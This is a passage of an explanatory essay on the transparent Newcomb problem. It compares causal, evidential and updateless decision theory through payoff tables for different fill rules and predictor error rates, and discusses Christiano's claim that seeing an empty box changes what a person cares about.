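# The Transparent Newcomb Problem and the Conflict Between the Versions of an Agent Who See Different Boxes

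## What is the transparent Newcomb problem, and what does each way of playing it pay?

The transparent Newcomb problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of what a person should choose given their beliefs and desires. A person can see into two boxes. The small box holds a modest sum, and the big box holds either a much larger sum or nothing. A predictor has already decided which, by forecasting how the person would behave on seeing it. The person may take the small sum or leave it. Before looking, almost anyone would gladly promise to leave it, because people who leave it tend to find the big box full. But a person who finds the big box empty gets nothing if they keep the promise.

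The puzzle is a variant of an older one in which the person can't see into one of the two boxes. According to *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009), William Newcomb stated the older version in 1960, and Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, credit Robert Nozick with introducing it to other philosophers in a 1969 essay. In the older version, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the person to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected them to take both. Nothing the person does now will change what is in the box.

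*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) assumes that the predictor is right 99% of the time. People who take only the opaque box then average $990,000, and people who take both average $11,000. Yet whatever the opaque box holds, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only that one. People can accept both facts and still disagree about which should guide the choice.

### Making the big box visible

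The transparent Newcomb problem replaces the opaque box with a glass one. The prize here is also smaller than usual, to keep the sums simple. The small box always holds $1,000, and the big box holds either $10,000 or nothing. To "take" means to take both boxes ("two-boxing" in the literature), and to "leave" means to leave the small box and take only the big one ("one-boxing"). The predictor fills the big box if and only if she expects the person to leave the small box whether the big one is full or empty.

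That last condition is the fill rule. The predictor must expect the person to leave the $1,000 both if they see $10,000 beside it and if they see nothing beside it. The person will face only one of these situations, so the other prediction is about what they would have done.

The problem doesn't require glass boxes, only that the person learns the predictor's decision before making their own. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, shows this by adapting a version by the philosopher James Joyce. In Joyce's version, a rich psychologist stops someone on the way to the bank on Monday and offers them a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he deposited $1,000,000 in their account if he expected them to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected them to accept it. Greene makes the problem transparent by having the psychologist tell the person, before they answer, whether he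 made the deposit.

### Three theories of choice

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that a person should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Its followers treat anything the act cannot affect as fixed, such as the contents of a box that the predictor filled or left empty yesterday.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that a person should choose the act that would be the best news, given everything they know. Its followers weigh each outcome by its probability given that they perform the act, so a forecast that is correlated with the act can affect their choice even though the act cannot change the forecast.

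Updateless decision theory (UDT), which dates to Wei Dai's 2009 work, is the view that a person should follow the policy that looks best from their standpoint before any observation. A policy assigns an action to each possible observation, so a follower of UDT who sees an empty box takes the action that the best policy assigns to empty boxes.

CDT and EDT are closer relatives than they look. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives one formula for both:

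EU(A) = U(O₁)·Cr(S₁) + … + U(Oₙ)·Cr(Sₙ)

Here EU(A) is the expected utility of an act A, each S is a possible state of the world, Cr(S) is the person's degree of belief in that state, and U(O) is the value of the outcome O that A produces in that state. The theories differ on what can count as a state. EDT requires states to be probabilistically independent of the act, while CDT requires them to be causally independent of it.

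In the ordinary problem, the choice of states changes which act the formula favors. A follower of EDT cannot use "the box is full" as a state, because its probability shifts with the act. They can use "the predictor is right", which has a probability of 99% for either act, and the formula then gives $990,000 for taking the opaque box alone and $11,000 for taking both. A follower of CDT can use "the box is full", since nobody's act causes it. If its probability is p, taking the opaque box alone is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is.

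Followers of CDT and EDT no longer disagree once the big box is visible. They already know what is in it, so both take the small box too, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out for the case where the big box is full. A follower of UDT leaves the small box. We can calculate what each plan pays without deciding whether taking the small box is a mistake.

### Four policies and a perfect predictor

The person might see the large box full or empty, and in either case can take one box or both, which makes four policies. Suppose first that the predictor never errs.

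| Policy | On seeing a full big box | On seeing an empty big box | What the predictor does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never take | leave | leave | fills the big box | $10,000 |
| Always take | take | take | leaves it empty | $1,000 |
| Take only when empty | leave | take | leaves it empty | $1,000 |
| Take only when full | take | leave | leaves it empty | $0 |

Never taking the $1,000 is the only policy that meets both parts of the fill rule. Someone who always takes it and someone who takes it only when the other box is empty will both find that box empty and get $1,000. They differ only in whether they would take the $1,000 if they saw a full box, which neither ever does.

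The odd policy is to take the $1,000 only when the other box is full. Someone who follows it loses the $10,000 because they would also take the $1,000 if they saw a full box, which never happens, and then turns down the $1,000 when they see the empty one.

A follower of UDT compares the options in the right-hand column as someone who has not yet looked would, and picks "never take". They then leave the small box even when the big one turns out to be empty, because they are following a plan chosen to get the big box filled.

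### When the predictor errs

The problem does not need the strong assumption of perfect prediction. In the simplest model of error, whatever a person's policy, there is a probability e that the big box is empty when the fill rule requires it to be full, or full when the rule requires it to be empty.

| Policy | Chance of seeing a full box | Average payoff in dollars | At e = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
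| Never take | 1 − e | 10,000(1 − e) | $9,900 |
| Always take | e | 1,000 + 10,000e | $1,100 |
| Take only when empty | e | 1,000 + 9,000e | $1,090 |
| Take only when full | e | 11,000e | $110 |

A person who always takes the $1,000 also gets the $10,000 when the predictor errs. A person who takes the $1,000 only when the other box is empty gets $1,000 with probability 1 − e and $10,000 with probability e, for an expected payoff of 1,000 + 9,000e dollars.

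The gap between never take and always take narrows as the predictor's error rate e rises. The two are equal when 10,000(1 − e) = 1,000 + 10,000e, which happens at e = 45%, where each averages $5,500. Above that rate, always take pays best. At e = 50%, the predictor is no more accurate than a coin toss, and always take averages $1,000 more than never take, the amount in the small box.

So a predictor who is right a little over 55% of the time is accurate enough to make never taking the small prize the most profitable policy. With a big prize B and a small prize s, the break-even accuracy is (B + s)/2B, which is 50.05% for Nozick's original amounts. The puzzle therefore works even if the predictor has quite ordinary judgment. Whether even such a predictor could exist in the right circumstances is still an open question. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) reports that José Luis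 Bermúdez examined the proposed real-life examples of Newcomb problems and accepted none of them. In response, the paper works through how a predictor who examines participants in a facility could reach significant accuracy, and finds it plausible that someone could face such a choice. That analysis covers the ordinary problem, where the participant cannot see the forecast.

Besides adding realism, the error rate makes it possible to see either a full or an empty big box under any policy. If the predictor is perfect, a person who never takes the small box never sees an empty big box, and a person with any other policy never sees a full one. Someone who sees a full box and considers taking the $1,000 is then considering an event that cannot occur. This is a particular problem for EDT, which uses the probability of each outcome given that the box is full and the person takes the $1,000. Calculating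 a conditional probability requires dividing by the probability of the condition, so the result is undefined if that probability is zero.

Any error rate above zero removes the difficulty. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, has a predictor who is right 99% of the time but not 99.9%, expressly so that nobody has to reason from "a visible impossibility". At e = 1%, about 100 of every 10,000 people who never take will see an empty box and get nothing, and about 100 of every 10,000 who always take will see a full one and get $11,000. Every combination of what people see and what they do therefore happens to somebody. This holds however small the error rate is, and at one error in a million, people who never take average $9,999.99.

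### Two other fill rules

The rule so far, which we can call the strict rule, depends on what the predictor expects the person to do both on seeing the big box full and on seeing it empty. Much of the literature uses a weaker rule, the full-box rule, under which the predictor fills the big box if and only if she expects the person to leave the small box on seeing the big one full. Yudkowsky and Soares use this rule, as do *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) and Arbital. Its mirror image is the empty-box rule, under which the predictor fills the big box if and only if she expects the person to leave the small box on seeing the big one empty.

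The payoffs under all three are below, with a perfect predictor first and the average at e = 1% in brackets.

| Policy | Strict rule | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never take | $10,000 ($9,900) | $10,000 ($9,900) | $10,000 ($9,900) |
| Always take | $1,000 ($1,100) | $1,000 ($1,100) | $1,000 ($1,100) |
| Take only when empty | $1,000 ($1,090) | $10,000 ($9,910) | $1,000 ($1,090) |
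| Take only when full | $0 ($110) | $0 ($110) | $11,000 ($10,890) |

The top two rows are the same under every rule, because a person who does the same thing whatever they see gives the predictor the same answer whichever question she asks. The choice of rule affects only people whose behaviour depends on what they see.

Under the full-box rule, the payoff from taking the small box only when the large one is empty rises from $1,000 to $10,000, the same as from never taking it. If the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, this policy pays more than never taking the small box, by $1,000e at an error rate of e, or $10 at 1%. Her prediction about what the person would do with an empty box doesn't affect whether she fills it, so if they find it empty through her mistake, they lose nothing by taking the $1,000. A follower of UDT would therefore take the small box beside an empty one and leave it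 beside a full one. The claim that UDT leaves the small box whatever the person sees holds under the strict rule but needs qualifying elsewhere. Once errors are possible, all the theories mentioned so far agree that, under the full-box rule, the person should take the small box when the large one is empty.

The full-box rule closely matches a well-known problem called Parfit's hitchhiker, named for the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take them to town only if she believes they will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She is very good at detecting lies, but she cannot force them to pay once they arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that paying her is precisely equivalent to leaving the small box beside a full one. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) draws the same parallel, comparing a person who sees two full boxes to the hitchhiker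 on reaching town. The parallel does not extend to the strict rule, because an abandoned hitchhiker never has to decide whether to pay, so the story has no counterpart to the choice beside an empty box.

Under the empty-box rule, "take only when full" goes from the worst policy to the best, and it pays $11,000. Someone who follows it wins the big prize because they would have left the $1,000 if the big box had been empty, and they take the small prize as well. If the predictor is perfect, they never see an empty box. At e = 1%, one in a hundred of them does, and gets nothing. A follower of UDT would also adopt this policy, provided the predictor is accurate enough. So the right plan for an empty box, judged before looking, is to leave the $1,000 under the strict and empty-box rules and to take it under the full-box rule.

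### What no predictor can do

All three rules depend on what a person would do on seeing the big box full or empty. A more natural rule is that the predictor fills the big box if and only if the person will in fact leave the small one. That rule works in the ordinary problem but fails when the big box is transparent, because the person can see the prediction before acting and choose based on it.

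The predictor cannot be right about someone who takes the small box only when the big box is full. If she fills the big box, the person sees the $10,000 and takes the small box too, so she should have left the big box empty. If she leaves it empty, the person leaves the small box, so she should have filled the big one. Arbital concludes that no predictor can follow this rule for every possible person. More knowledge or computing power would not help, since she could know everything about this person and still have no correct move.

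Someone who takes the small box only when the large one is empty causes the opposite problem, because either prediction would come true. If the predictor fills the large box, they leave the small one, and if she leaves the large one empty, they take the small one. The rule therefore does not settle what goes in the large box. Actual behaviour fixes a single answer only for the two steady policies, always taking the small box and always leaving it.

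These problems don't arise when the question is what the person would do. Their policy settles how they would respond to a full box or an empty one before the predictor touches the boxes, and her decision about the boxes doesn't change either response. The policy "take only when full" then poses no puzzle. Under the strict rule, the predictor leaves the box empty and the person leaves the small one. Her prediction is still correct, because the person would have taken the small box if they had seen a full one.

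The drawback is that her accuracy becomes hard to check. Under the strict rule, taking the $1,000 shows that she was wrong if the other box is full and right if it is empty. Leaving the $1,000 beside an empty box shows neither. The person may protest that they would have left it beside a full box too, but nobody can test that. Under the full-box rule, no behaviour in front of an empty box is evidence either way. Arbital's entry describes a hypothetical record in which everyone who saw a full box left the $1,000, while some who saw an empty box were indignant at having missed out. The entry concludes that, given how well the predictor does in the cases that can be tested, the indignant people are probably wrong about what they would have done with a full box.

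The payoffs above also assume that how a person would respond to seeing the big box full or empty is a settled fact about them, which a good judge of character might discover. Arbital credits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota with a scheme that breaks this assumption to exploit the predictor under the full-box rule. The person has until the end of the day to choose, and resolves to leave the small box if and only if the S&P 500 share index closes up. If the big box is full, the predictor must have expected the index to rise, so the person can spend the afternoon buying options on that forecast before making the choice. The information could be worth far more than what is in the boxes. To stay reliable against such people, the predictor would need to foresee the stock market.

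### Who made both boxes transparent?

Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the transparent problem to Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* appeared in 2006, but the central idea is at least 25 years older. Greene traces it to the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper and quotes the 1981 reprint of their paper, in which the subject is "to take the contents of the opaque box first and learn what it is" and then decide whether to take the thousand dollars in the second box.

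*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* came out earlier (Gibbard and Harper 1978), and Gibbard and Harper had circulated a discussion paper under the same title in January 1976. The variant may date back to the discussion paper, but the passage Greene quotes is evidence only that the reprint contains it.

In Gibbard and Harper's story, the second box is opaque, and the subject opens it before choosing. The choice is the same as if both boxes were transparent, or if the psychologist announced whether he had made the deposit, as in Greene's version. But in the quoted passage Gibbard and Harper don't specify which hypothetical response the predictor forecasts, so the problem is incomplete for anyone whose choice depends on what they find. Yudkowsky and Soares supply the missing condition, the full-box rule, when they present Drescher's variant. Gibbard and Harper have the better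 claim to the idea of choosing after the contents are known, and Drescher to the version with two transparent boxes.

The word "transparent" can mislead readers tracing this history. Greene warns that Parfit, David Gauthier and John Broome also use it in this context, but that all three apply it to the chooser rather than the boxes, meaning that other people can predict what the person will do.

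## Does seeing the contents change what the person wants, or only what they know?

Under the strict rule, a follower of EDT who has not yet looked at the boxes would choose "never take" as their policy if they could choose one. Once they see an empty box, they take the $1,000. The obvious explanation is that they have learned something. In a 2022 essay, the computer scientist Paul Christiano suggested another explanation, that seeing the empty box changes what the person cares about. Before looking, they care about every version of themselves they might turn out to be, each in proportion to its probability. Afterwards, they no longer care about the versions who saw a full box. If that is right, EDT and UDT differ more in what the chooser wants than in how to choose.

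The diagnosis fits followers of CDT less well. They favor "never take" only if asked before the predictor makes her forecast. After that, they treat the contents of the large box as fixed, so they would decide to take the small box even without looking inside the large one. The person discussed below therefore follows EDT, except where a source is about CDT.

### A creature with new goals every midnight

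Christiano begins with a simple creature that pursues its goals rationally on any given day but gets entirely new goals at midnight. On Monday it tries to create art and beauty, on Tuesday joy and happiness, and on Wednesday perhaps something else.

The creature makes no mistake when it drops the art on Tuesday. On Monday it had good reason to prevent the change if it could, because nobody else would continue its project. But it no longer has that reason on Tuesday, and living in the same body doesn't give it a reason to finish Monday's work. Christiano thinks the choice between calling the creature one agent or a new agent each day is only a matter of words. The example shows that a creature can work against itself over the week without being irrational on any day.

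People undergo a milder change in what they want as time passes. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, presents UDT as an answer to conflicting desires over time. It compares these conflicts with hyperbolic discounting, in which the value people place on a reward is roughly inversely proportional to how long they must wait for it. Suppose someone divides each reward by the number of weeks until it arrives. They then value $100 in one week and $200 in two weeks equally. The passing of time alone can reverse their preference between these rewards. A year before the $100 is due, they prefer to wait the extra week for the $200, but on the day before it is due, they prefer the $100.

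The comparison fits the midnight creature better than it fits the boxes. In the transparent Newcomb problem, time alone doesn't change a follower of EDT, who could avoid the change by not looking, as Christiano points out. So the creature example supports only the conditional claim that if seeing an empty box changes a person's goals, acting on the new goals need not be irrational. Christiano needs a separate argument that seeing the box changes those goals at all.

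### The bell and the two cities

Paul Christiano imagines that at 7 AM he thinks there is a 50% chance that a bell will ring at 8. He cares equally about the happiness of the Paul who will hear it and the Paul who won't, so if one of them must stub his toe, he doesn't mind which. At 8:01, after hearing the bell, he would much rather the Paul who didn't hear it had the stubbed toe.

The natural reply is that his beliefs changed but his preferences did not. He had always cared about what happens to Paul, and at 8 AM he found out what that was.

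Nothing in his choices could refute this. Say a stubbed toe is one unit of harm, and he must accept either a stub if the bell rings or a stub if it does not. At 7 AM each arrangement has an expected harm of half a unit. After the bell rings, he prefers the stub that depended on silence, and two different explanations give this same ranking. Perhaps his probability for the bell has gone from ½ to 1, so the stub that depended on the bell now has an expected harm of one unit and the other has none. Or perhaps he still weighs the two worlds at ½ each but no longer cares about his toe in the silent world, so the first stub still counts as half a unit and the other as nothing.

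Christiano therefore changes the example. Someone duplicates him at 7 AM and sends the copies to two cities. A bell will ring in only one of them. Until a copy learns which city he is in, he is indifferent between the two Pauls. When he hears the bell, his preferences shift as they did in the original example. But he already knew that both Pauls exist and have toes, so this time he has not learned which of two worlds is real.

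A defender of the simple view could reply that perhaps Paul always cared about himself and was merely unsure which of the two Pauls he was. To rule that out, Christiano goes back to the moment before the copying, when there is only one Paul. He knows that he is about to become two and where each will go. He isn't unsure which Paul he is, and he cares about both of the people he will become. By the time the bell has rung, the Paul who hears it cares about only one of them, a change Christiano describes as becoming "parochial".

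### Caring about "me" all along

Even this does not refute the rival reading. An indexical preference is about what happens to me, here and now, rather than in the world at large. Such a preference can stay the same while its object changes. A traveler who always wants good weather "here" cares about Paris on Monday and Rome on Tuesday, but the journey hasn't changed their tastes. Similarly, before the copying, Paul wants things to go well for him and wonders which copy he will become. He cares about both because he might become either, and he learns from the bell which one he became.

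Christiano finds this unpersuasive because he sees no reason to think there is a fact about which copy he will become. At 7 AM he can know every physical detail of the duplication and still find no answer. But he doesn't insist on this view. He says that either his preferences change or they stay fixed while a concept such as "the real me" changes its meaning, and that "it all amounts to the same thing."

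This seems fair for the two cities. The traveler may like sunshine as much as ever, but he no longer hopes for a clear day in Paris. Similarly, the copy who hears the bell will let the other copy stub his toe, while the man before the copying would have stopped him from doing so if he could. Saying that the preference stayed constant doesn't resolve this conflict.

The reply works less well where nobody makes a copy. In the original bell case there is one city and one Paul, so "me" refers to the same man at 7 AM and at 8:01. "What actually happens to me" also refers to the same events at both times, though at 7 AM he doesn't yet know what they will be. Neither of Christiano's two options describes him. No concept has changed its meaning, and we needn't suppose that a preference changed, because he has learned an ordinary fact. Similarly, a man who buys a lottery ticket hopes that the self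 who wins will enjoy the money, and when he loses, we don't say he has stopped caring about that self.

The single-city case also has no counterpart to the man before the copying, whose even-handed concern did not depend on ignorance. The Paul of the single city is even-handed at 7 AM because he is ignorant, and he stops being even-handed once he is no longer ignorant. The usual version of the box problem resembles the single-city case, because one person looks into one box and finds it empty. To apply the argument from copying, Christiano would need the version of that person who sees a full box to exist somewhere, as the Paul in the other city does.

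A knowledge-only reading still owes an explanation of why learning should set a person against their own plan, because usually it doesn't. The value of a plan is a sum over the things the person might observe:

value of plan = Σ P(observation) × (average payoff of the planned act, given that observation)

In most situations, the act planned for one observation affects only that observation's term in the expected payoff, so the act that looks best in advance still looks best when the observation comes. In the transparent problem, the planned act can affect other terms too. Suppose someone would leave the small box when the large box is full. Under the strict rule, planning to take the small box when the large one is empty raises the payoff in that case by $1,000. But at an error rate of 1%, it also cuts the probability of a full box from 99% to 1%, so "take only when empty" averages much less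 than "never take".

The earlier self counts both effects. The empty-box version counts only the $1,000, since for them a full box now has zero probability. The person values a dollar in the actual world as much as before and has updated their beliefs correctly, so new knowledge alone can produce the conflict. Christiano's change of preference could also describe the same behavior, but the single-box case doesn't require that description.

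### A conflict without any news

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a case in which the acts that should carry out a plan differ from it, even though the person learns nothing relevant along the way. The case, called Newcomb Insurance, comes from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the person to take only that box. The person takes either the opaque box or both. Then, before the opaque box is opened, the person must bet on whether the predictor foresaw their choice. Betting that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

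| Plan | She expected one box | She expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

A follower of CDT who could settle both choices at once would reject any plan that includes betting that the predictor was right. In either column, taking one box and betting that she was right pays $50 less than taking both boxes and betting that she was wrong. Likewise, taking both boxes and betting that she was right pays $50 less than taking one box and betting that she was wrong. Yet a person who decides about the boxes first and then considers the bet trusts the predictor and bets that she was right.

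The person's basic desires haven't changed. Schwarz's explanation is that they control different things at different times. They can't yet place the bet when they choose boxes, and by the time they can, it is too late to revise that choice. He says a person should treat their own future acts like those of another agent, and that evaluating whole plans assumes control that nobody in the story has.

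Likewise, the earlier self compares policies, while the version who sees an empty box controls only one act and can't affect the full box. Schwarz's case isn't a perfect match, since he is defending CDT and the person in his story can't see the forecast, whereas the person who sees the empty box has learned something decisive. But a mismatch between plan and act is evidently poor evidence that someone's preferences have changed, since it can arise when both preferences and relevant knowledge stay the same.

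### Altruists, and worlds that did not come about

Christiano's examples use stubbed toes because the pain affects only the person who stubs the toe. With money, the result depends on what the person wants it for. Suppose Paul is an altruist who would spend any extra money on improving the world. In the two cities, he will give up $1 so that his copy gets $2, both before and after the bell, because the copy can spend the money just as well and he doesn't care which of them does the good. His preferences don't change, and he and his copy have no conflict.

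With a single city, unlike with two, it also matters whether the altruist still cares, once the bell has rung, about the people of the silent world, which turned out not to be the real one. Caring about other people doesn't settle this, because someone can give equal weight to every person in the actual world and none to people who would have existed, or would have been better off, had things gone differently.

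Altruism alone does not make someone leave the $1,000 beside an empty box. An altruist who cares only about the actual world takes the money and gives it away, because leaving it helps nobody in that world. An altruist who also cares about the worlds that did not come about leaves it, because people who would leave it get $10,000 for their cause 99 times in 100. A selfish person could also go either way, at least in principle, depending on whether they still care about all the selves they might have been.

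Christiano does not think rationality settles the matter. He can imagine minds that care about everyone equally, minds that care only about their own future experiences, and minds that still care about worlds they know to be unreal. He thinks most people feel at least some pull towards caring only about this world. He reports that his own altruistic concern roughly survives learning that a world is unreal, but his self-interested concern does not.

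He also notices that intuitions depend on why things turned out as they did. If the bell rang by objective chance, we can imagine distant planets, or other branches of reality, where the same chance fell the other way for someone just like Paul. We can't do this if it rang because of a logical necessity he hadn't worked out, such as whether some far-off digit of pi is even. It is also hard to imagine such a counterpart in the case of the boxes. When someone who always takes the small box finds the big one empty, it is empty because of how they are disposed to choose, and a version of them could have seen it full only if the predictor had made a mistake.

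### Three selfish agents

Wei Dai came close to Christiano's diagnosis eleven years earlier in *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), which describes three ways to build a selfish agent. The first agent values its own perceptions, like AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner. The second has a detailed description of itself in its goals from its creation, and those goals never change. The third starts out caring about everyone, but with each observation it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

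The narrowing agent is a design based on Christiano's person at the boxes. It is a variant of UDT, so it doesn't discard the possibility of a full box when it sees an empty one. It takes the $1,000 because it no longer cares about the versions of itself that saw a full box (provided it is also indifferent to whether they exist). The agent that values its perceptions also takes the $1,000, but it does so because its beliefs rule out the full box while its values stay the same, so an observer couldn't tell from their choices which agent's values had changed.

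Dai tests his designs on a problem called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin. On tails she asks the agent for money, and on heads she gives the agent a larger sum, but only if she predicts that it would have paid on tails. The perception agent and the narrowing agent both refuse to pay after tails, even though before the toss they would have wanted to be agents who pay. The agent with the built-in description avoids this conflict because it values the same individual's welfare in every possible history. For the same reason, it leaves the small box under the strict rule.

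Dai doubts that people are agents of that steady kind, since nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their head. One reader objected that a pointer could replace the description. A file position stored on a computer still refers to the same data if someone moves the whole machine, and refers to different data only if someone transfers the number to another machine. This is a good defense of constant selfish preferences in ordinary life, but it fails when a person is duplicated, because the two copies of the pointer refer to two different people.

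The discussion under Dai's post contains an example of this. Someone is about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for themselves and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, an egoist wants that copy to choose the two units, but the copy, also an egoist, chooses the one. The two disagree even though the agent values its own perceptions throughout and nothing in its goals makes it stop caring about anyone.

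### What a ticket is worth in Room 1

An example from the researcher Stuart Armstrong shows that the two descriptions can lead to different choices, so it matters which one we use. An experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she creates one woman, in Room 1. If it lands tails, she creates two identical women, one in Room 1 and one in Room 2. The experimenter will tell the woman in Room 1 which room she is in and offer to sell her a ticket that pays $1 on heads. What is the most a selfish woman should pay for it?

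Before she knows her room, Armstrong's woman considers a ticket that costs x dollars. On heads she gains 1 − x. On tails she has an even chance of being in Room 2 and paying nothing, so she loses x/2 on average. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the ticket is worth buying if (1 − x) − x/2 > 0, that is, if it costs less than 67 cents. Once she learns that she is in Room 1, she no longer cares about the woman in Room 2. Her loss on tails becomes the full x, so the condition becomes (1 − x) − x > 0, and she will pay no more than 50 cents. Armstrong comments that telling her the room is "not only changing their information, but also changing their utility."

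Someone who thinks she has only learned something would calculate differently. Suppose she begins with a probability of ½ for heads and Room 1, ¼ for tails and Room 1, and ¼ for tails and Room 2. Learning that she is in Room 1 rules out the last possibility and leaves heads twice as likely as tails. The ticket is then worth 67 cents to her, which is what she planned to pay. If she instead begins by treating the three situations as equally likely, she plans to pay 50 cents and later does. Her plan and her act agree in both cases. The reversal appears only because Armstrong holds the odds of the coin fixed and lets her wants change.

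Dai thought that this kind of accounting went wrong in simple cases. Suppose an experimenter takes 100 people, tosses a coin, and tells 99 of them the true result and the other one the opposite. You hear "heads", so a ticket that pays $1 on heads should be worth up to 99 cents to you. But suppose you keep the coin at even odds and respond to the news only by narrowing your concern to the people who heard "heads", whose average outcome you now care about. If each of them buys a ticket at price x, the average is a loss of x on tails, when only one person heard "heads", and a gain of 1 − x on heads, when 99 did. You would therefore pay no more than 50 cents, as if you had learned nothing.

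Dai's calculation averages what happens to the people you care about. If you add it up instead, 99 gains of 1 − x are weighed against a single loss of x, and the price returns to 99 cents. In his first reply, Armstrong considered all 100 people and got the same figure. He allowed that anyone who considers only those who heard "heads" must take into account how much more likely that report is if the coin landed heads. So a change in what someone wants can have the same effect as a change in belief, but only if you account for how many people are in each situation.

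The transparent Newcomb problem has one person in either case, so none of this arithmetic arises. The verdict of "just words" is therefore easier to defend here than for Armstrong's rooms, and for a different reason from the one Christiano gives.

### Do the theories answer different questions?

The disagreement may come from a difference in what the theories evaluate, rather than in what the person wants or knows. EDT and CDT identify the best act, UDT identifies the best policy, and both answers may be correct. William MacAskill makes a version of this point in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Under functional decision theory (FDT), people should choose as if they were settling the output of their decision procedure wherever it runs, including inside a forecast. MacAskill replies that a follower of CDT can hold that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma and also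 that the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Similarly, in the transparent Newcomb problem, taking the $1,000 would be the right act even though it would be better to be the sort of person who never takes it. Cole Wyeth makes a similar distinction in *What makes a theory of intelligence useful* between an action theory, which concerns the best action, and a policy theory, which concerns the best way of making decisions when the environment may read the policy directly.

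The calculations do have different inputs, but a person in front of an empty box still has to decide whether to take the small box. They can know that taking it is the best act and that never taking it is the best policy, and still not know what to do.

Abram Demski, a decision theorist sympathetic to UDT, argues against the reconciliation in his essay *Coherent Care*. He first distinguishes two things people call a decision problem. One is a "decision-point", a state of mind together with the available actions. For example, I see an empty box and can take the small box or leave it. This framing suits an adviser. Demski prefers the view of a designer, who wants to know how a decision procedure will perform in use. For the designer, a decision problem is a function that takes a whole decision procedure and returns what happens, possibly with some chance involved.

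Demski's reason is that some decision-points describe situations that some people could never be in. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is correlated with cancer only because a genetic lesion tends to cause both. CDT recommends smoking. But if everyone in the population follows CDT and knows it, everyone smokes, and the person can no longer believe that the statistics about smokers and non-smokers apply to them. The story has no flaw as a decision-point, but a follower of CDT can be in it only if they have been given false beliefs. Demski thinks it is unfair to blame a theory for what it recommends to someone who has been misinformed.

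Demski thinks the transparent Newcomb problem is sound, although it seems to have the same defect because someone who never takes the small box hardly ever sees an empty big one. We can take any decision procedure, work out what it would do beside a full box and beside an empty one, fill the box accordingly and see what happens. He calls a problem "observation calibrated" if, whenever it presents the procedure with an observation, the beliefs it supplies match the true probabilities given that observation. The transparent Newcomb problem meets this condition. If we then judge procedures by their average results, leaving the small box does best, and Demski concludes that the dispute is no longer about which question somebody is asking.

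That argument depends on the fill rule. Demski states the problem with the full-box rule, then says that some people do better because they would leave the small box when the large one is empty. Under the full-box rule, they gain nothing from being willing to do so, as the previous section showed. He says in a note that the differences between fill rules don't matter much on most theories, but his conclusion about the empty box holds only under the strict rule or the empty-box rule.

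Demski also acknowledges that UDT picks the best procedure for a given problem only if it starts from the right initial probabilities, which the problem doesn't supply. A follower of EDT needs only their present beliefs. A competing standard, "subjective-state calibration", requires a procedure's beliefs to be accurate across all the occasions on which it has them, including when the predictor is only posing a hypothetical. An imagined person could then believe only that the box appears to be full. This standard favors theories in which agents update on what they see. Demski leans towards observation calibration because it seems more general to him, but he can imagine concluding that the two standards are equally expressive.

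The step to average results is the weakest part of the argument. *You're Not One "You"*, an essay written in defense of EDT, illustrates this with a small version of counterfactual mugging. Alice accepts a coin toss on behalf of Bob and Clare. On heads, Bob gets $2, but only if the predictor expects that Clare would pay $1 on tails. Alice cares equally about Bob and Clare, who each care only about themselves. She wants Clare to be someone who would pay, because the toss then gives the two of them a combined 50 cents on average. Once Clare sees tails, she would rather keep her dollar, and nobody would call that a reasoning error.

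Suppose one person is called Alice before the toss, Bob after heads, and Clare after tails. People who pay do better on average if we count the winnings from Alice's position, while a person always does best by using everything they know if we count them from Clare's. Each theory does best by its own measure, so comparing winnings can't settle which measure to use. Demski makes his conclusion conditional on accepting average performance as the measure, but a follower of EDT has little reason to accept it.

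He also has an argument that doesn't rest on winnings. An agent in nature is a bundle of parts that serve common purposes. A shark's skin helps it glide through the water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. The parts generally don't work against one another, and good advice shouldn't make them do so. If we separate the theory of acts from the theory of policies, we lose sight of what makes a series of decisions the decisions of one agent. As a first attempt at a test, Demski suggests that a set of decisions is in conflict if some other set would be better by the standards of at least one of them and worse by the standards of none.

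But this argument applies to the empty-box version only if they still share a purpose with the earlier self, which Christiano denies. Demski seems to see the difficulty, and he ends by sketching a theory in which an agent can be uncertain about what it cares about. He divides the possible worlds into groups accordingly. If a single group contains every world, the agent should behave as UDT recommends, but if the division is fine enough, each observation helps to settle which worlds matter, and the agent should update. Someone who won't pay the mugger after tails may simply want their money in the real world, and they learned from the coin which world that was. Demski says he has not fully worked this out. If it can be made to work, a person who wants money only in the world they are actually in may take the $1,000 beside an empty box and still be a single agent.

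## How do the interests of the empty-box and full-box versions collide?

Demski's sketch tries to treat the person as a single agent, whereas Christiano says the person who sees an empty box ends up "in conflict with other very similar copies of themselves". We can examine this conflict by treating the empty-box and full-box versions as two players in a game, each with one choice to make, and working out what each stands to win.

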